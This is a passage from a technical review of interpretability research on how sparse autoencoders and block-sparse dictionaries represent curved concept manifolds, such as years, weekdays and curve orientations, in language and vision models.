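where $d_i$ is the direction of atom $i$ and $z_i(x)$ is its strength. The group should have no more atoms than the manifold has ambient dimensions. The atoms then act as axes, and the manifold's shape is visible in their strengths.

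Their first theorem gives conditions that guarantee capture. The dictionary must contain $k$ atoms that span the manifold's $k$-dimensional subspace, the SAE must reconstruct the manifold accurately, and the largest overlap $\mu$ between any two atoms in the dictionary must satisfy

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}.$$

This last condition, called *incoherence*, prevents other atoms from replacing the right ones. The limit is 0.33 for a circle and 0.06 for a nine-dimensional curve like the helix for numbers.

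Real dictionaries don't come close to meeting this condition. Even 32,768 random directions in Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 dimensions would include a pair that overlaps by about 0.09, so the guarantee would fail for manifolds of more than about five dimensions. Engels and colleagues' clusters show that trained dictionaries contain many pairs with overlaps above 0.5, so for them the guarantee fails even for a circle.

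The proof also replaces the encoder with matching pursuit, an algorithm that adds atoms one at a time and allows negative strengths. An SAE needs three or four atoms to cover a circle around the origin, and their overlaps of −0.5 or −1 are too large in magnitude for the theorem to apply. The theorem therefore describes an ideal case, and an SAE that fails to capture a manifold in practice doesn't contradict it.

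Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain account of the same work, describes three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- In *shattering*, separate atoms cover separate regions. Sixteen atoms around a circle with one active at a time are an example.
- In *compact capture*, all the points share one small group of atoms, such as the four that point right, up, left and down.
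- In *dilution*, each point activates several atoms that do partly the same job, and the set changes gradually along the manifold. An example would be sixteen atoms around a circle with five active at every point.

All three can reconstruct the manifold well. Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the worst for interpretation, because its atoms are neither clean axes nor clean landmarks.

They tested this on artificial data with 48 known manifolds. These were six versions each of eight shapes (circles, spheres, doughnuts, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, discs and line segments), placed at random angles in a 128-dimensional space. Each test point was the sum of contributions from four manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms and set the number of active atoms, $k$, to values between 3 and 25. To measure how well an SAE captured a manifold, they picked the few atoms whose directions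 best fitted it, switched off the rest, and computed the $R^2$ of the reconstruction.

As the number of active atoms, $k$, increased, the SAEs went from shattering to compact capture and then to dilution, with the best capture near $k = 4$. These changes came from $k$ rather than a shortage of atoms in the dictionary. The 48 manifolds have 126 dimensions in total, so 252 atoms would have been enough for two per dimension.

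Capture at $k = 4$ can't have been complete, though, because these manifolds have 2.6 dimensions on average, and describing four of them takes about ten numbers rather than four. The score is also too strict for atoms that can't be negative. The four-atom solution captures a circle perfectly, but any two of its atoms explain only half of the variance. A fairer test would allow up to two atoms per dimension.

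Bhalla and colleagues also prove that SAEs built on reference points, like SpaDE, can't separate the manifolds in an additive mixture. Each reference point has to match a whole activation, so it represents a combination of positions, one on each active manifold. If two circles are always active together and each needs 16 tiles, the SAE needs 256 reference points to cover every combination, whereas an ordinary SAE needs 32 atoms. Hindupur and colleagues' experiments left open whether weights that add up to 1 suit activations with several concepts at once, and this proof answers that question.

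### Years, weekdays and temperatures in Llama

For the test on a real model, Bhalla and colleagues used layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and nine concepts: colours, temperatures, ages, places, weekdays, years, formality, sentence length and political bias. To study years, for example, they recorded activations at the last token of "The date is" followed by a year. They trained ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with about 33,000 or 66,000 atoms, and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance.

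None of the five designs captured the manifolds compactly. Reconstruction kept improving as the researchers allowed more atoms, and it levelled off only when the number of atoms was well above each manifold's ambient dimension. The atoms rebuilt each curve piece by piece, much as short straight segments approximate a circle. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime.

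The evidence for dilution is good, but it doesn't establish that curvature is the cause. The main result is an average over all nine concepts, and the researchers class four of them (temperature, age, formality and sentence length) as lines. A straight line needs at most two atoms, one for each end. If the SAEs diluted these concepts too, either the lines are really curved or something other than curvature spreads them out. The SAEs were also trained on only 500 million tokens, while Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion for a far smaller model, so some of the redundancy might disappear with more training.

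Along the curve of years, each of the leading atoms became more and then less active over a limited range, and the ranges overlapped. Most SAEs had some atoms that tracked the decade and others that were active on years with the same last digit. The last-digit atoms may be responding to the token rather than to a position on the curve, because Llama 3.1 splits a year like 1987 into "198" and "7", so the last token is just the final digit.

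For the weekdays, the researchers also fed the SAEs artificial points from the space around the circle and coloured each point by its most active atom. As Hindupur and colleagues had predicted, TopK atoms divided the space by angle, while ReLU atoms with an L1 penalty divided it with flat cuts. The design of the SAE therefore affects the boundaries between tiles.

Bhalla and colleagues compare the atoms to place cells, which are neurons in the hippocampus that each become active when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. No single cell represents the animal's location, but the activity of the whole population does. The similarity has a mathematical basis. *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019), a review, describes what happens when a code has to preserve the similarities between inputs without using negative numbers. For points on a circle, the best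 such code is a set of overlapping local detectors, each with the shape of a truncated cosine. A ReLU atom with a negative offset has the same shape,

$$\text{ReLU}(\cos\theta - t),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from the atom's direction and $t$ sets the width of the range.

The best code depends on what it is for. *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022) notes that place cells are the best code for circles and spheres, but its own model covers unlimited space and has to support movement through it. That model produces grid cells, which are active at many regularly spaced locations. Llama's last-digit atoms, which are active for one year in every ten, look more like grid cells than place cells.

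The comparison with place cells is limited because they are part of the animal's brain, while atoms are part of a tool that researchers train afterwards. If non-negative codes tend to tile any curve, finding tiles in an SAE is not evidence that the language model divides the curve the same way.

### Finding the atoms that belong together

If each atom covers only part of a manifold, one has to find the whole group of atoms to see the manifold's shape. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms by the overlap of their directions, which works when neighbouring tiles point in similar directions. This method fails for compact capture, because the right and up atoms on the circle are perpendicular and the right and left atoms are opposites. The directions of distant tiles on a long curve may not overlap either.

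Bhalla and colleagues group atoms by when they are active instead. Simple counts of how often two atoms are active together can mislead, because some atoms are active on almost everything, and two atoms can also be correlated only because both are related to a third. To remove these effects, the researchers used the *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $s_i$ be 1 if atom $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. The model assigns each pattern of activity a probability

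$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often atom $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between atoms $i$ and $j$, and is zero exactly when the two are independent given the states of all the other atoms.

With only two atoms, the coupling has a simple formula:

$$J = \frac{1}{4}\log\frac{P(\text{both})\,P(\text{neither})}{P(\text{first only})\,P(\text{second only})}$$

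The table applies it to made-up pairs in which each atom is active 10% of the time.

| Pair | Both active | Each alone | Neither | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated atoms | 1% | 9% | 81% | 0 |
| Two axes of a captured manifold | 8% | 2% | 88% | 1.29 |
| Two tiles of a shattered manifold | 0.1% | 9.9% | 80.1% | −0.63 |

Tiles that are almost never active together are therefore also coupled, but negatively. Compact capture should produce mostly positive couplings within a group, shattering mostly negative ones, and dilution a mixture. A captured circle would also have some negative couplings, since its right and left atoms are never active together. The method first looks for groups of atoms with strong couplings of either sign. It then runs PCA on each group's activity and keeps the groups in which a few components explain most of the variance, as they should if the atoms cover a low-dimensional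 shape.

On the artificial data, the method recovered groups of atoms that matched the true manifolds, most cleanly when 8 to 16 atoms were active, a range that includes the ten or so needed for a full description. In a BatchTopK SAE for Llama with 64 active atoms, it found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, which the researchers already knew about. It also found a group they had not been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. This is the strongest result for the method because no one had supplied the concept or an order for its values.

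The evidence that the Ising model is the right tool is weaker. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on three known manifolds (colours, weekdays and temperatures), using the top three atoms for each. Ising couplings and a simple measure of co-activation separated the manifolds best, while ordinary correlation and overlap between directions failed to separate them. Nine atoms are too few to show that the Ising model improves on co-activation, which takes much less computation. A dictionary of 32,768 atoms has about 537 million possible couplings.

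The method also works least well on the kind of SAE that researchers have in practice. Many atoms help represent more than one manifold, which blurs the boundaries between groups, and the mixed signs in dilution produce less distinct groups than capture or shattering does. The researchers call the procedure a workaround. Goodfire has since argued that SAEs fragment a manifold's geometry without losing it and, to avoid this fragmentation, has built dictionaries whose units are small groups of directions.

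### Does tiling explain the earlier failures?

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling can partly explain why SAEs trained with different seeds disagree, why single atoms steer poorly and why their labels can mislead. The case is strongest for seeds, but the simplest version of it fails. Suppose two SAEs each place $n$ atoms evenly around a circle, starting at different angles. Each atom's cosine similarity to its nearest counterpart is at least $\cos(\pi/n)$, which is 0.71 for four atoms and 0.92 for eight. Paulo and Belrose counted 0.7 as a match, so these atoms would look stable across seeds.

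Two sets of axes that span the same subspace can differ more when the subspace has more dimensions. In ten dimensions, an atom from one set can have a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with every axis of the other. Consistent with this, Bhalla and colleagues found that atoms from different SAEs matched poorly in direction and in activity on random text, but their activity matched well on inputs from a single manifold.

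*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence. The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in their initial weights, and counted how often each atom reappeared in the others with an overlap of at least 0.7. About 52% of the atoms reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. More training did not remove the unstable atoms, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

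The unstable atoms changed from run to run, but they spanned nearly the same subspace each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, while atoms for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They conclude that different seeds often divide the same region in different ways, as the tiling explanation predicts.

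However, these regions don't look like the manifolds in this debate. The unstable atoms in GPT-2 spanned around 60% of the available dimensions, far more than a handful of circles would need. They were active less often than stable atoms, and 39% of their automatic explanations mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable atoms. Removing them had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable atoms as stable ones. The toy model contained no curves, only too many directions for its space. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that their mechanism accounts for every unstable atom.

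Tiling alone also doesn't easily explain the differences between SAE designs. The L1 penalty encourages continued tiling, but SAEs with that penalty were the most stable, with 0.3% unstable atoms at about 62 active atoms per token. The TopK SAE with 64 active atoms had 10% unstable atoms, although it also reconstructed activations better. One possible reason is that the L1 penalty favours some sets of directions over others, while TopK does not distinguish between sets that reconstruct equally well. Instability would then come from having several equally good descriptions, whether or not they involve tiles.

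Splitting and absorption don't require manifolds either. Chanin and colleagues had already shown this for absorption with a toy model, and Dorrell proves more generally that an optimal dictionary can't contain an atom that is active only when another one is. It instead has atoms for separate categories, such as labradors and other dogs. Among 3,700 frequently active atoms in a GPT-2 SAE, no pair violated the corresponding condition.

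Steering with a single tile is difficult because the tile points to only one place on a curve. For example, if the days of the week lie on a flat circle, adding one unit of the Wednesday atom to a Monday activation produces the wrong day, because the result points exactly in Tuesday's direction. Getting within 10 degrees of Wednesday takes 5.7 units, which makes the activation 5.6 times its normal length and takes the model far outside its usual range. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found a similar effect on artificial manifolds of adjustable curvature. Straight steering pushed points further off the manifold as the curvature or the steering strength increased, and its performance collapsed at high curvature.

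But if every weekday had its own perpendicular direction, getting within 10 degrees of Wednesday would also take 5.7 units and leave the activation 5.8 times too long. The excess length comes from adding Wednesday without removing Monday. Only passing through Tuesday on the way is specific to the circle. Wurgaft and colleagues did not test single SAE atoms, so their results don't show how much of the atoms' poor performance comes from tiling.

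*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) offers an explanation for why some atoms steer poorly that doesn't involve geometry. Some atoms mainly respond to a concept in the input, while others mainly make the model produce it. The study scores each atom for both roles, based on the tokens its direction would promote if read as the model's final output. Atoms with high output scores steered much better, while atoms with high input scores steered poorly even when they seemed relevant to the concept. This fits the *AxBench* result that choosing atoms for detection didn't improve steering. The geometric explanation could also hold, because an atom could both cover a small stretch of a curve and have little effect on the output. To test the two explanations, researchers could compare steering with an input atom, an output atom and a whole group of atoms on the same manifold.

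Tiling is the most direct explanation for misleading labels. In Goodfire's temperature example, one atom is labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". Each label is accurate for the range where its atom is active, but neither shows that the atoms belong to one temperature scale, so anyone who reads the labels one at a time will see two separate topics.

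Other labels are poor for reasons that grouping can't fix. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Automatic labels for some atoms still scored highly at predicting when those atoms would be active, although few atoms reappeared with another seed.

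## Dictionaries whose units are small subspaces, 2026

Regrouping an SAE's atoms after training works only partly, so several teams have built the groups into the dictionary from the start. In June 2026, Fel and colleagues introduced the *block-sparse featurizer* (BSF). Its dictionary consists of small groups of directions, called *blocks*, that are each on or off as a whole. Few blocks are active for any one input, but the coordinates inside an active block can take any values. Statisticians have used this kind of sparsity since the 2000s.

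### A price for each active block

A BSF reconstructs an activation as

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} z_g D_g,$$

where $D_g$ contains the $b$ directions of block $g$ and $z_g$ is a list of $b$ coordinates. With $b = 1$, this is an SAE whose atoms can have negative strengths.

Fel and colleagues derive the training objective from assumptions about how activations arise. Each block is on with a small probability $\pi$. If it is on, its coordinates are equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius $R$. The sum of the active blocks then picks up random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Under these assumptions, the most probable code for an activation is the one that minimises

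$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - zD \rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active blocks}), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,V_b\right),$$

where $V_b$ is the volume of the ball in $b$ dimensions. The penalty is a fixed price for switching a block on, and the price rises with the size of the block. For example, with $\pi = 0.01$, $R = 10$ and $\sigma = 1$, it is 7.6 for a single direction, 10.3 for a two-dimensional block and 12.9 for a three-dimensional one. A larger block has to earn its extra dimensions by reducing the error, but one block of three directions is still much cheaper than three separate atoms, which would cost 22.8. The exact price depends on the units for $R$, because the derivation compares a probability with a probability density. It therefore supports the form of the penalty better than its size.

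The penalty depends on a block only through the length of its coordinate vector, $\lVert z_g \rVert$, which is zero when the block is off. Length is used because the axes inside a block are arbitrary. Rotating the block's directions can change a point's coordinates from (3, 4) to (5, 0) without changing the reconstruction. An L1 penalty would be 7 for the first pair and 5 for the second, while the length is 5 for both. Any penalty that is unaffected by rotation can depend only on the length.

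Finding the best set of blocks exactly is too hard in general, so Fel and colleagues tried three approximations. The *Vanilla* BSF learns a separate encoder and decoder and keeps the $k$ blocks with the greatest length. The *Grassmannian* BSF selects blocks the same way but keeps the directions within each block perpendicular and uses them for both encoding and decoding. The *Group Lasso* BSF replaces the count of active blocks with the sum of their lengths and shortens every block by a learned threshold.

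Suppose three blocks have coordinates (3, 4), (1, 2) and (0.6, 0.8), with lengths of 5, 2.24 and 1. With $k = 2$, the Vanilla and Grassmannian versions keep the first two blocks unchanged and set the third to zero. A Group Lasso with a threshold of 2 gives (1.8, 2.4), about (0.1, 0.2) and (0, 0). Like the L1 penalty in an SAE, it has the drawback of shrinking the blocks it keeps. None of the versions applies a ReLU, which would confine each block to a wedge of its subspace.

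A block's length shows how strongly the concept is present, much like the strength of an SAE atom, and its coordinates show where on the concept's shape the activation lies, which a single atom cannot show. Because the axes are arbitrary, Fel and colleagues run PCA on everything the block contributes and use the components as axes. For images, they turn the first three components into colours. In one example, a block is active over a rabbit's whole face, with the eyes and the nose in different colours.

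### Known shapes and the length of a description

To test whether training finds the right blocks, Fel and colleagues made artificial activations from 128 known factors, half straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each activation was the sum of four factors. They matched each factor to the block whose activity best predicted its presence, and measured how well that block alone reconstructed the factor's contribution. The three BSFs reached an average $R^2$ of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with 0.99 for an oracle given the true active subspaces and about 0.53 for an SAE. The SAE was allowed as many atoms per factor as the factor had dimensions, with negative weights permitted, so two atoms would have been enough for a circle. The artificial data follow the BSF's assumptions exactly, so the test shows that training can find such units where they exist, but not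 whether real networks contain them.

The true factors behind real activations are unknown, and reconstruction accuracy is not a fair way to compare dictionaries, because it improves with more blocks, more active blocks and larger blocks. Fel and colleagues therefore asked how many bits it would take to transmit an activation at a fixed accuracy. To choose that accuracy, they coarsened the activations of DINOv3, a vision model from Meta that gives each small patch of an image its own activation. Image classification and segmentation barely got worse until $R^2$ fell to about 0.8, while depth estimation needed an $R^2$ of about 0.9.

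The message has four parts: which blocks are active, their coordinates, the remaining error, and a share of the cost of the dictionary itself. The first part accounts for most of the difference between blocks and atoms. Naming $k$ active blocks out of $G$ takes

$$\log_2 \binom{G}{k}$$

bits. Choosing 20 of 5,000 blocks takes about 185 bits. If every block has three directions, the same dictionary contains 15,000 atoms, and choosing 60 of those separately takes about 560 bits. Both codes then have to transmit 60 coordinates.

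This saving of 375 bits assumes that the SAE needs 60 atoms. If every concept were a single direction, 20 atoms would be enough, and choosing 20 of 15,000 takes only 216 bits. At 5 bits per coordinate, the SAE's message would then be 316 bits long, against 485 for the blocks, which would waste two of every three coordinates. The two messages would be equally long at about 32 atoms, or 1.6 per block, so blocks give a shorter description only if concepts use more than one dimension fairly often.

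In DINOv3, small subspaces apparently give shorter descriptions than single directions. With errors of up to 20% of the variance, the Grassmannian BSF did so at every dictionary size and level of sparsity, and blocks of two to four dimensions were best. For the Vanilla BSF, the best size was between one and three, so single directions sometimes gave the shortest descriptions. Fel and colleagues note that description length changes little near the best block size, and they trust the overall direction of the effect more than any particular size.

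### How many dimensions a concept uses

A block may use fewer dimensions than it has. Fel and colleagues measured this with the *stable rank*, which is roughly the total variance of a block's coordinates divided by the variance along its strongest direction. It is 1 for a block that uses one direction and 3 for a block that uses three equally. In DINOv3, the average stable rank levelled off between two and four, even when blocks had 16 dimensions. They conclude that the model's concepts are roughly three-dimensional on average.

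That number depends heavily on the measure. The effective rank, a second measure, gives more weight to weaker directions, and by it Vanilla and Grassmannian blocks used about 60% or more of their 16 dimensions, or roughly ten. So the typical block seems to have a few strong dimensions and many weaker ones. It is unclear whether the weaker ones belong to the concept or come from other concepts that leak into the block.

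Some blocks tracked properties of a scene rather than objects. The researchers rendered twelve 3D models under a virtual sun, moved the sun, and searched for blocks that changed with the light. One block followed the brightness of the scene and another followed the amount of shadow, regardless of which object was in view. This is a good check because the renderer supplies the true values. However, the first block matched the true brightness through its length, which is a single number, so this match doesn't require a block.

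Blocks also detected image classes better than SAE atoms did, and their activity formed smoother patches across an image, by a factor of about five for four-dimensional blocks. The smoothness fits the idea that a block stays active while a property changes gradually. The class scores are less convincing because the researchers fitted the best direction inside the block for each class, which can't be done with a single atom.

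### One block for every curve

The best worked example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google released in 2014. It contains well-known neurons that each respond to curves within a narrow range of orientations and together cover most of the full 360 degrees. SAEs had covered most of the missing orientations, but with a separate atom for each range. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF with 16-dimensional blocks and found one block that was active for curves at every orientation.

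As a curve turns through a full circle, the block's contribution traces a closed loop. Like the loop of months, this loop is a sum of waves, or Fourier modes, and the $n$-th mode moves around a circle $n$ times per turn. The first mode held 59% of the variance, the second 18% and the third 12%. The second mode has the same value for a curve and for that curve rotated by half a turn, which explains an older puzzle about why some families of curve neurons respond to both.

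Fel and colleagues checked that the higher modes were real, since enough waves can fit any shape. They kept the first mode of the input, replaced the rest with random noise of equal size, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third modes then each accounted for only 0.04% of the variance. In the network's original response, the first three modes accounted for 44%, 26% and 17%, so the block captures the shape but makes it somewhat rounder.

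A concept with a stable rank of three may not fit into a three-dimensional block, as this curve also shows. If each mode spreads evenly over its plane, the strongest direction holds about 29% of the variance, so the stable rank is about 3.4. But the first three modes alone occupy six dimensions.

Finding the whole loop in one block makes the curve neurons easier to understand together, but it doesn't show that later layers treat orientation as one variable.

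Fel and colleagues tested whether blocks can be used to control SDXL, an image generator from Stability AI. They prompted it for a pretzel and, for four steps of generation, fixed the pretzel block at one of the values it takes naturally. Different values produced different kinds of pretzel. For hats, men and cups of coffee, they fitted a flexible grid to the block's activations and generated an image at each grid point. Neighbouring points gave similar images, although neither axis of the grid had a clear meaning. The evidence is a set of pictures, with no numerical comparison to steering with SAE atoms.

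### Blocks that split and blocks that merge

In August 2026, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, repeated the test on artificial manifolds and got a worse result. They trained Grassmannian BSFs with 256 three-dimensional blocks on 128 features, again with four active at a time. The features occurred independently in one version of the data, and some tended to occur together in the other. The table gives the mean $R^2$ for recovering a feature.

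| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, atoms as they are | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, atoms grouped with ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, atoms grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The BSF did best, and correlations between features didn't affect it, whereas they caused errors in the methods that group atoms by when they are active. But 0.77 is well below the 0.93 to 0.97 that Fel and colleagues reported. Part of the gap may come from tuning, since Fel and colleagues reported each method's score at its best settings. The SAE may also have been at a disadvantage, because it had about 12 active atoms per input, to match the four blocks of three, while four of these features have only about seven dimensions between them. Bhalla and colleagues found dilution when too many atoms were active.

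Much of the BSF's loss came from splitting features across blocks. Over ten runs with different seeds, a single block nearly always captured a line, sphere, helix or torus, but other shapes were sometimes split across two. Every feature fitted into one block in at least one run. Changing the number of blocks didn't stop the splitting, and every feature split when eight blocks were active instead of four.

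Two blocks that share a feature end up with nearly perpendicular parts of it, such as the height of a helix and its circular motion, whereas tiles in an SAE cover different stretches of a curve. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs of blocks through training. Both blocks began to specialise in the feature at about the same time and at first became more alike. They then moved apart, probably because each learned from the inputs on which it was active, which reinforced their differences. Once each block covers something the other misses, removing either would increase the error. Jerpelea and Ananthram say they don't fully understand the process.

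Their remedy, *Tournament Top-K*, changes how the BSF selects blocks. For each input, it goes through the blocks from longest to shortest, skips any block that overlaps noticeably with one it has already accepted, and gives the accepted block a win. Since two blocks that share a feature can no longer be active together, each has to learn to reconstruct the whole feature, so they become more alike. When their overlap passes a second, higher threshold, the block with more wins permanently excludes the other. The rule starts only after about 16 passes through the data, because early in training even blocks that will settle on different features overlap. On the correlated data, it raised the share of well-recovered features from 77% to 90%.

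Blocks can also merge unrelated features. Because every block had three dimensions, a single block sometimes held up to three separate one-dimensional features. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried to fix this by mixing block sizes, with 128 blocks of one dimension, 38 of two and 90 of three. The three-dimensional blocks tended to be longer and were selected too often. Dividing each length by the square root of the block's number of dimensions favoured the one-dimensional blocks instead. Penalizing blocks for each dimension, which is close to the method Fel and colleagues derived, also failed. A dictionary with the right assignment would have had a lower loss, but training didn't reach it because moving a feature to another block raises the loss for a long time before lowering it.

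Jerpelea and Ananthram found that most features were spread over several blocks in DINOv3 and in CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions. They had to switch off quite a few blocks at once to see the expected effect, which weakens the hope of finding a concept by looking at one block.

In November, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) tried to solve this with labels in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*. They used outlines of labelled objects, such as birds and doughnuts, to choose each block's starting directions, then rewarded blocks for reconstructing what distinguishes an object from its background. AI judges assessed whether pairs of image patches on which a block was most active shared a specific meaning. They found a shared meaning in 93.4% of pairs with GGF and 59.9% with a Vanilla BSF. A Vanilla BSF with the same rewards, but without GGF's starting directions and adaptive weighting,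 reached 67.9%.

In a larger dictionary, the best single block captured 42.8% of the contrast between an object and its background with GGF, compared with 21.4% with a Vanilla BSF. GGF reconstructed less of the variance, 76.9% compared with 80.4% for the Vanilla BSF. Most of the gain in capture came from the rewards, while the starting directions mainly improved how well blocks located objects.

Much of the appeal of these dictionaries is that they might find concepts nobody has labelled. To test whether training with labels helps with such concepts, Chang and Krutsylo withheld the labels for half of the categories. At a false-alarm rate of about 5%, a single GGF block detected 66% of the images that contained an object from these categories, compared with 57% for a Vanilla block, so the benefit partly carried over. However, these objects still appeared in the training images, and the researchers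 used labels afterwards to pick the block for each category.

### Other units with several dimensions

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed a design close to the BSF, called SASA, for language models. They start with a theorem about how many atoms an SAE needs. If a feature has $d$ dimensions and length $t$, and at most $k < d$ atoms can be active, then reconstructing it to within an error of $\varepsilon$ takes at least

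$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

atoms, where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. For a three-dimensional feature and one active atom, halving the error multiplies this minimum by four. With two active atoms, the factor is only 1.4, and with three, three atoms are enough for any accuracy. The theorem assumes that the feature fills a whole patch of the sphere in its subspace. A circle does this in its plane, but a thin curve that winds through nine dimensions doesn't, so the formula doesn't apply to the curves for numbers and character counts.

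SASA selects whole groups, as a BSF does, but handles concepts of different sizes in another way, by adding a penalty that tends to remove unneeded dimensions from each group. In Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 SAE atoms that responded to names of months, but only 8 SASA groups. Two of these groups accounted for 67% of the total activity, while the twelve most important SAE atoms accounted for 28%. In the most active group, the months formed a complete ring in calendar order. Comparing the number of groups with the number of atoms favors SASA, because each group contains several directions. In GPT-2, where both methods had the same budget, SASA showed less absorption and predicted the members of a concept family better from a few coordinates, but its reconstructions were worse.

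Francel's SMixAE also selects a few multi-dimensional units, called experts, but it partly suppresses negative values before they reach an expert's coordinates. It reached an $R^2$ of 0.71 in the artificial test by Fel and colleagues. Allowing signed values and selecting units by length, as in a Vanilla BSF, raised this to 0.85.

A *mixture of factor analysers* (MFA) divides activation space into regions instead. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, trained MFAs with 1,000 to 32,000 regions on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The model for an activation in region $k$ is

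$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of the region, $W_k$ contains ten directions along which activations in that region vary, and $\epsilon$ is noise. One region in Llama covers genres of film and fiction, for example, and its directions separate fantasy from television series and spy stories.

The formula contains only one region, so an MFA describes a union of subspaces, whereas a BSF describes sums of them. Suppose one concept contributes (1, 0) and another contributes (0, 1). An activation with both is at (1, 1). An MFA with a region for each concept can mix them only with weights that add up to 1, and the closest it gets is (0.5, 0.5). The weights represent uncertainty about which region the activation belongs to, and can't represent both concepts being present. In the artificial test, an MFA reached an $R^2$ of only 0.38. When Fel and colleagues added together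 the subspaces it had learned, the score rose to 0.88, so the MFA had found useful subspaces but combined them incorrectly.

Even so, MFAs did well on language models. In one benchmark, researchers look for the part of an activation that determines which continent a model assigns to a city. MFA scored 82% on Llama and 86% on Gemma, compared with 71% and 72% for SAEs. For steering on Gemma, pulling activations towards a region's centre had a median score roughly twice that of SAE atoms, although prompting was still better. Weighting by size of contribution, Shafran and colleagues judged 96% of an MFA's description of an activation to be interpretable, against 29% for SAEs. But the criteria differed, since an SAE atom's label had to fit the text, while an MFA's offset only had to place the activation among similar examples.

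A likely reason a model that can't add does so well is that the centre of a region is an average of whole activations. The centre therefore includes everything typical of a kind of text, which helps with steering towards a theme but doesn't separate the concepts that make up the theme. An MFA also fragments themes. Of 670 regions the researchers examined, 61% had at least one close neighbour with the same theme. Emotions, for instance, were split into separate regions for happiness, surprise and so on.

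*Bilinear autoencoders* change the arithmetic instead of the unit's size. An SAE atom measures a single overlap, $w \cdot x$. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use units that measure sums of squared overlaps, such as

$$(w_1 \cdot x)^2 + (w_2 \cdot x)^2.$$

If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular and span the plane of a circle with radius 1, this sum equals 1 at every point of the circle, so one unit can detect the whole circle, much as the length of a block does. With a minus sign in place of the plus, the unit detects the first direction without the second. The autoencoder has to reconstruct all products of pairs of entries in $x$, rather than $x$ itself.

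Squaring removes the sign, so a unit built from one direction covers both ends of a line but can't tell them apart. An SAE needs two atoms to cover both ends. Seeing where an activation lies on a shape requires projecting it onto the unit's main directions and looking at the plot. An earlier version, *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), combined up to ten strongly interacting units and plotted activations along their three main directions. Some plots showed smooth curved surfaces, and others showed separate clusters or straight lines.

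In Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, Dooms and colleagues found units for years and for places in the United States, among others. Units with several directions reconstructed activations better than units with one. They also found that autoencoders with different constraints learned different dictionaries but recovered the same subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues had found something similar for SAEs with different seeds. No one has yet tested whether changing these units changes the model's output in the expected way.

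### What a flat block leaves out

A block shows which directions belong together, but not what shape the activations form within it. A two-dimensional block that contains a circle can also represent the circle's centre, or a point at three times its radius. Steering along the circle therefore still requires fitting a curve to the block's activations, as Fel and colleagues did with the grid for SDXL.

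Block size limits which curves fit in a single block. The helix for numbers can spread over nine dimensions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-count curve needs six, so three-dimensional blocks would have to split both. Larger blocks would hold them but leave more room for unrelated features. When Jerpelea and Ananthram used blocks to compare two models, one block often combined a feature unique to one model with an unrelated feature unique to the other. A three-dimensional cloud of points in a block therefore doesn't prove that the model has a three-dimensional feature. One would still have to test whether the cloud can be split into separate features, for example with the separability index of Engels and colleagues.

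A block's length also doesn't always show whether its concept is present. Suppose that temperature runs along a line from −1 for cold to 1 for hot. For a text about a lukewarm bath, the temperature block has a length near zero and is unlikely to be among the longest, so the dictionary treats the text as if it didn't mention temperature. Circles and spheres centered on the origin don't have this problem, because all their points are the same distance from it.

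### From images to language

Fel and colleagues tested only vision models, and they suspect blocks would be the wrong unit for language or video. Position, lighting and viewpoint vary continuously in images, which produces low-dimensional surfaces. Concepts in text may instead form hierarchies, overlap, or depend on what came earlier, and Fel and colleagues expect such structures to need different dictionaries. The months in SASA and the regions in MFA show that units with several dimensions can be useful in language models, but neither result establishes that most concepts in text need them.

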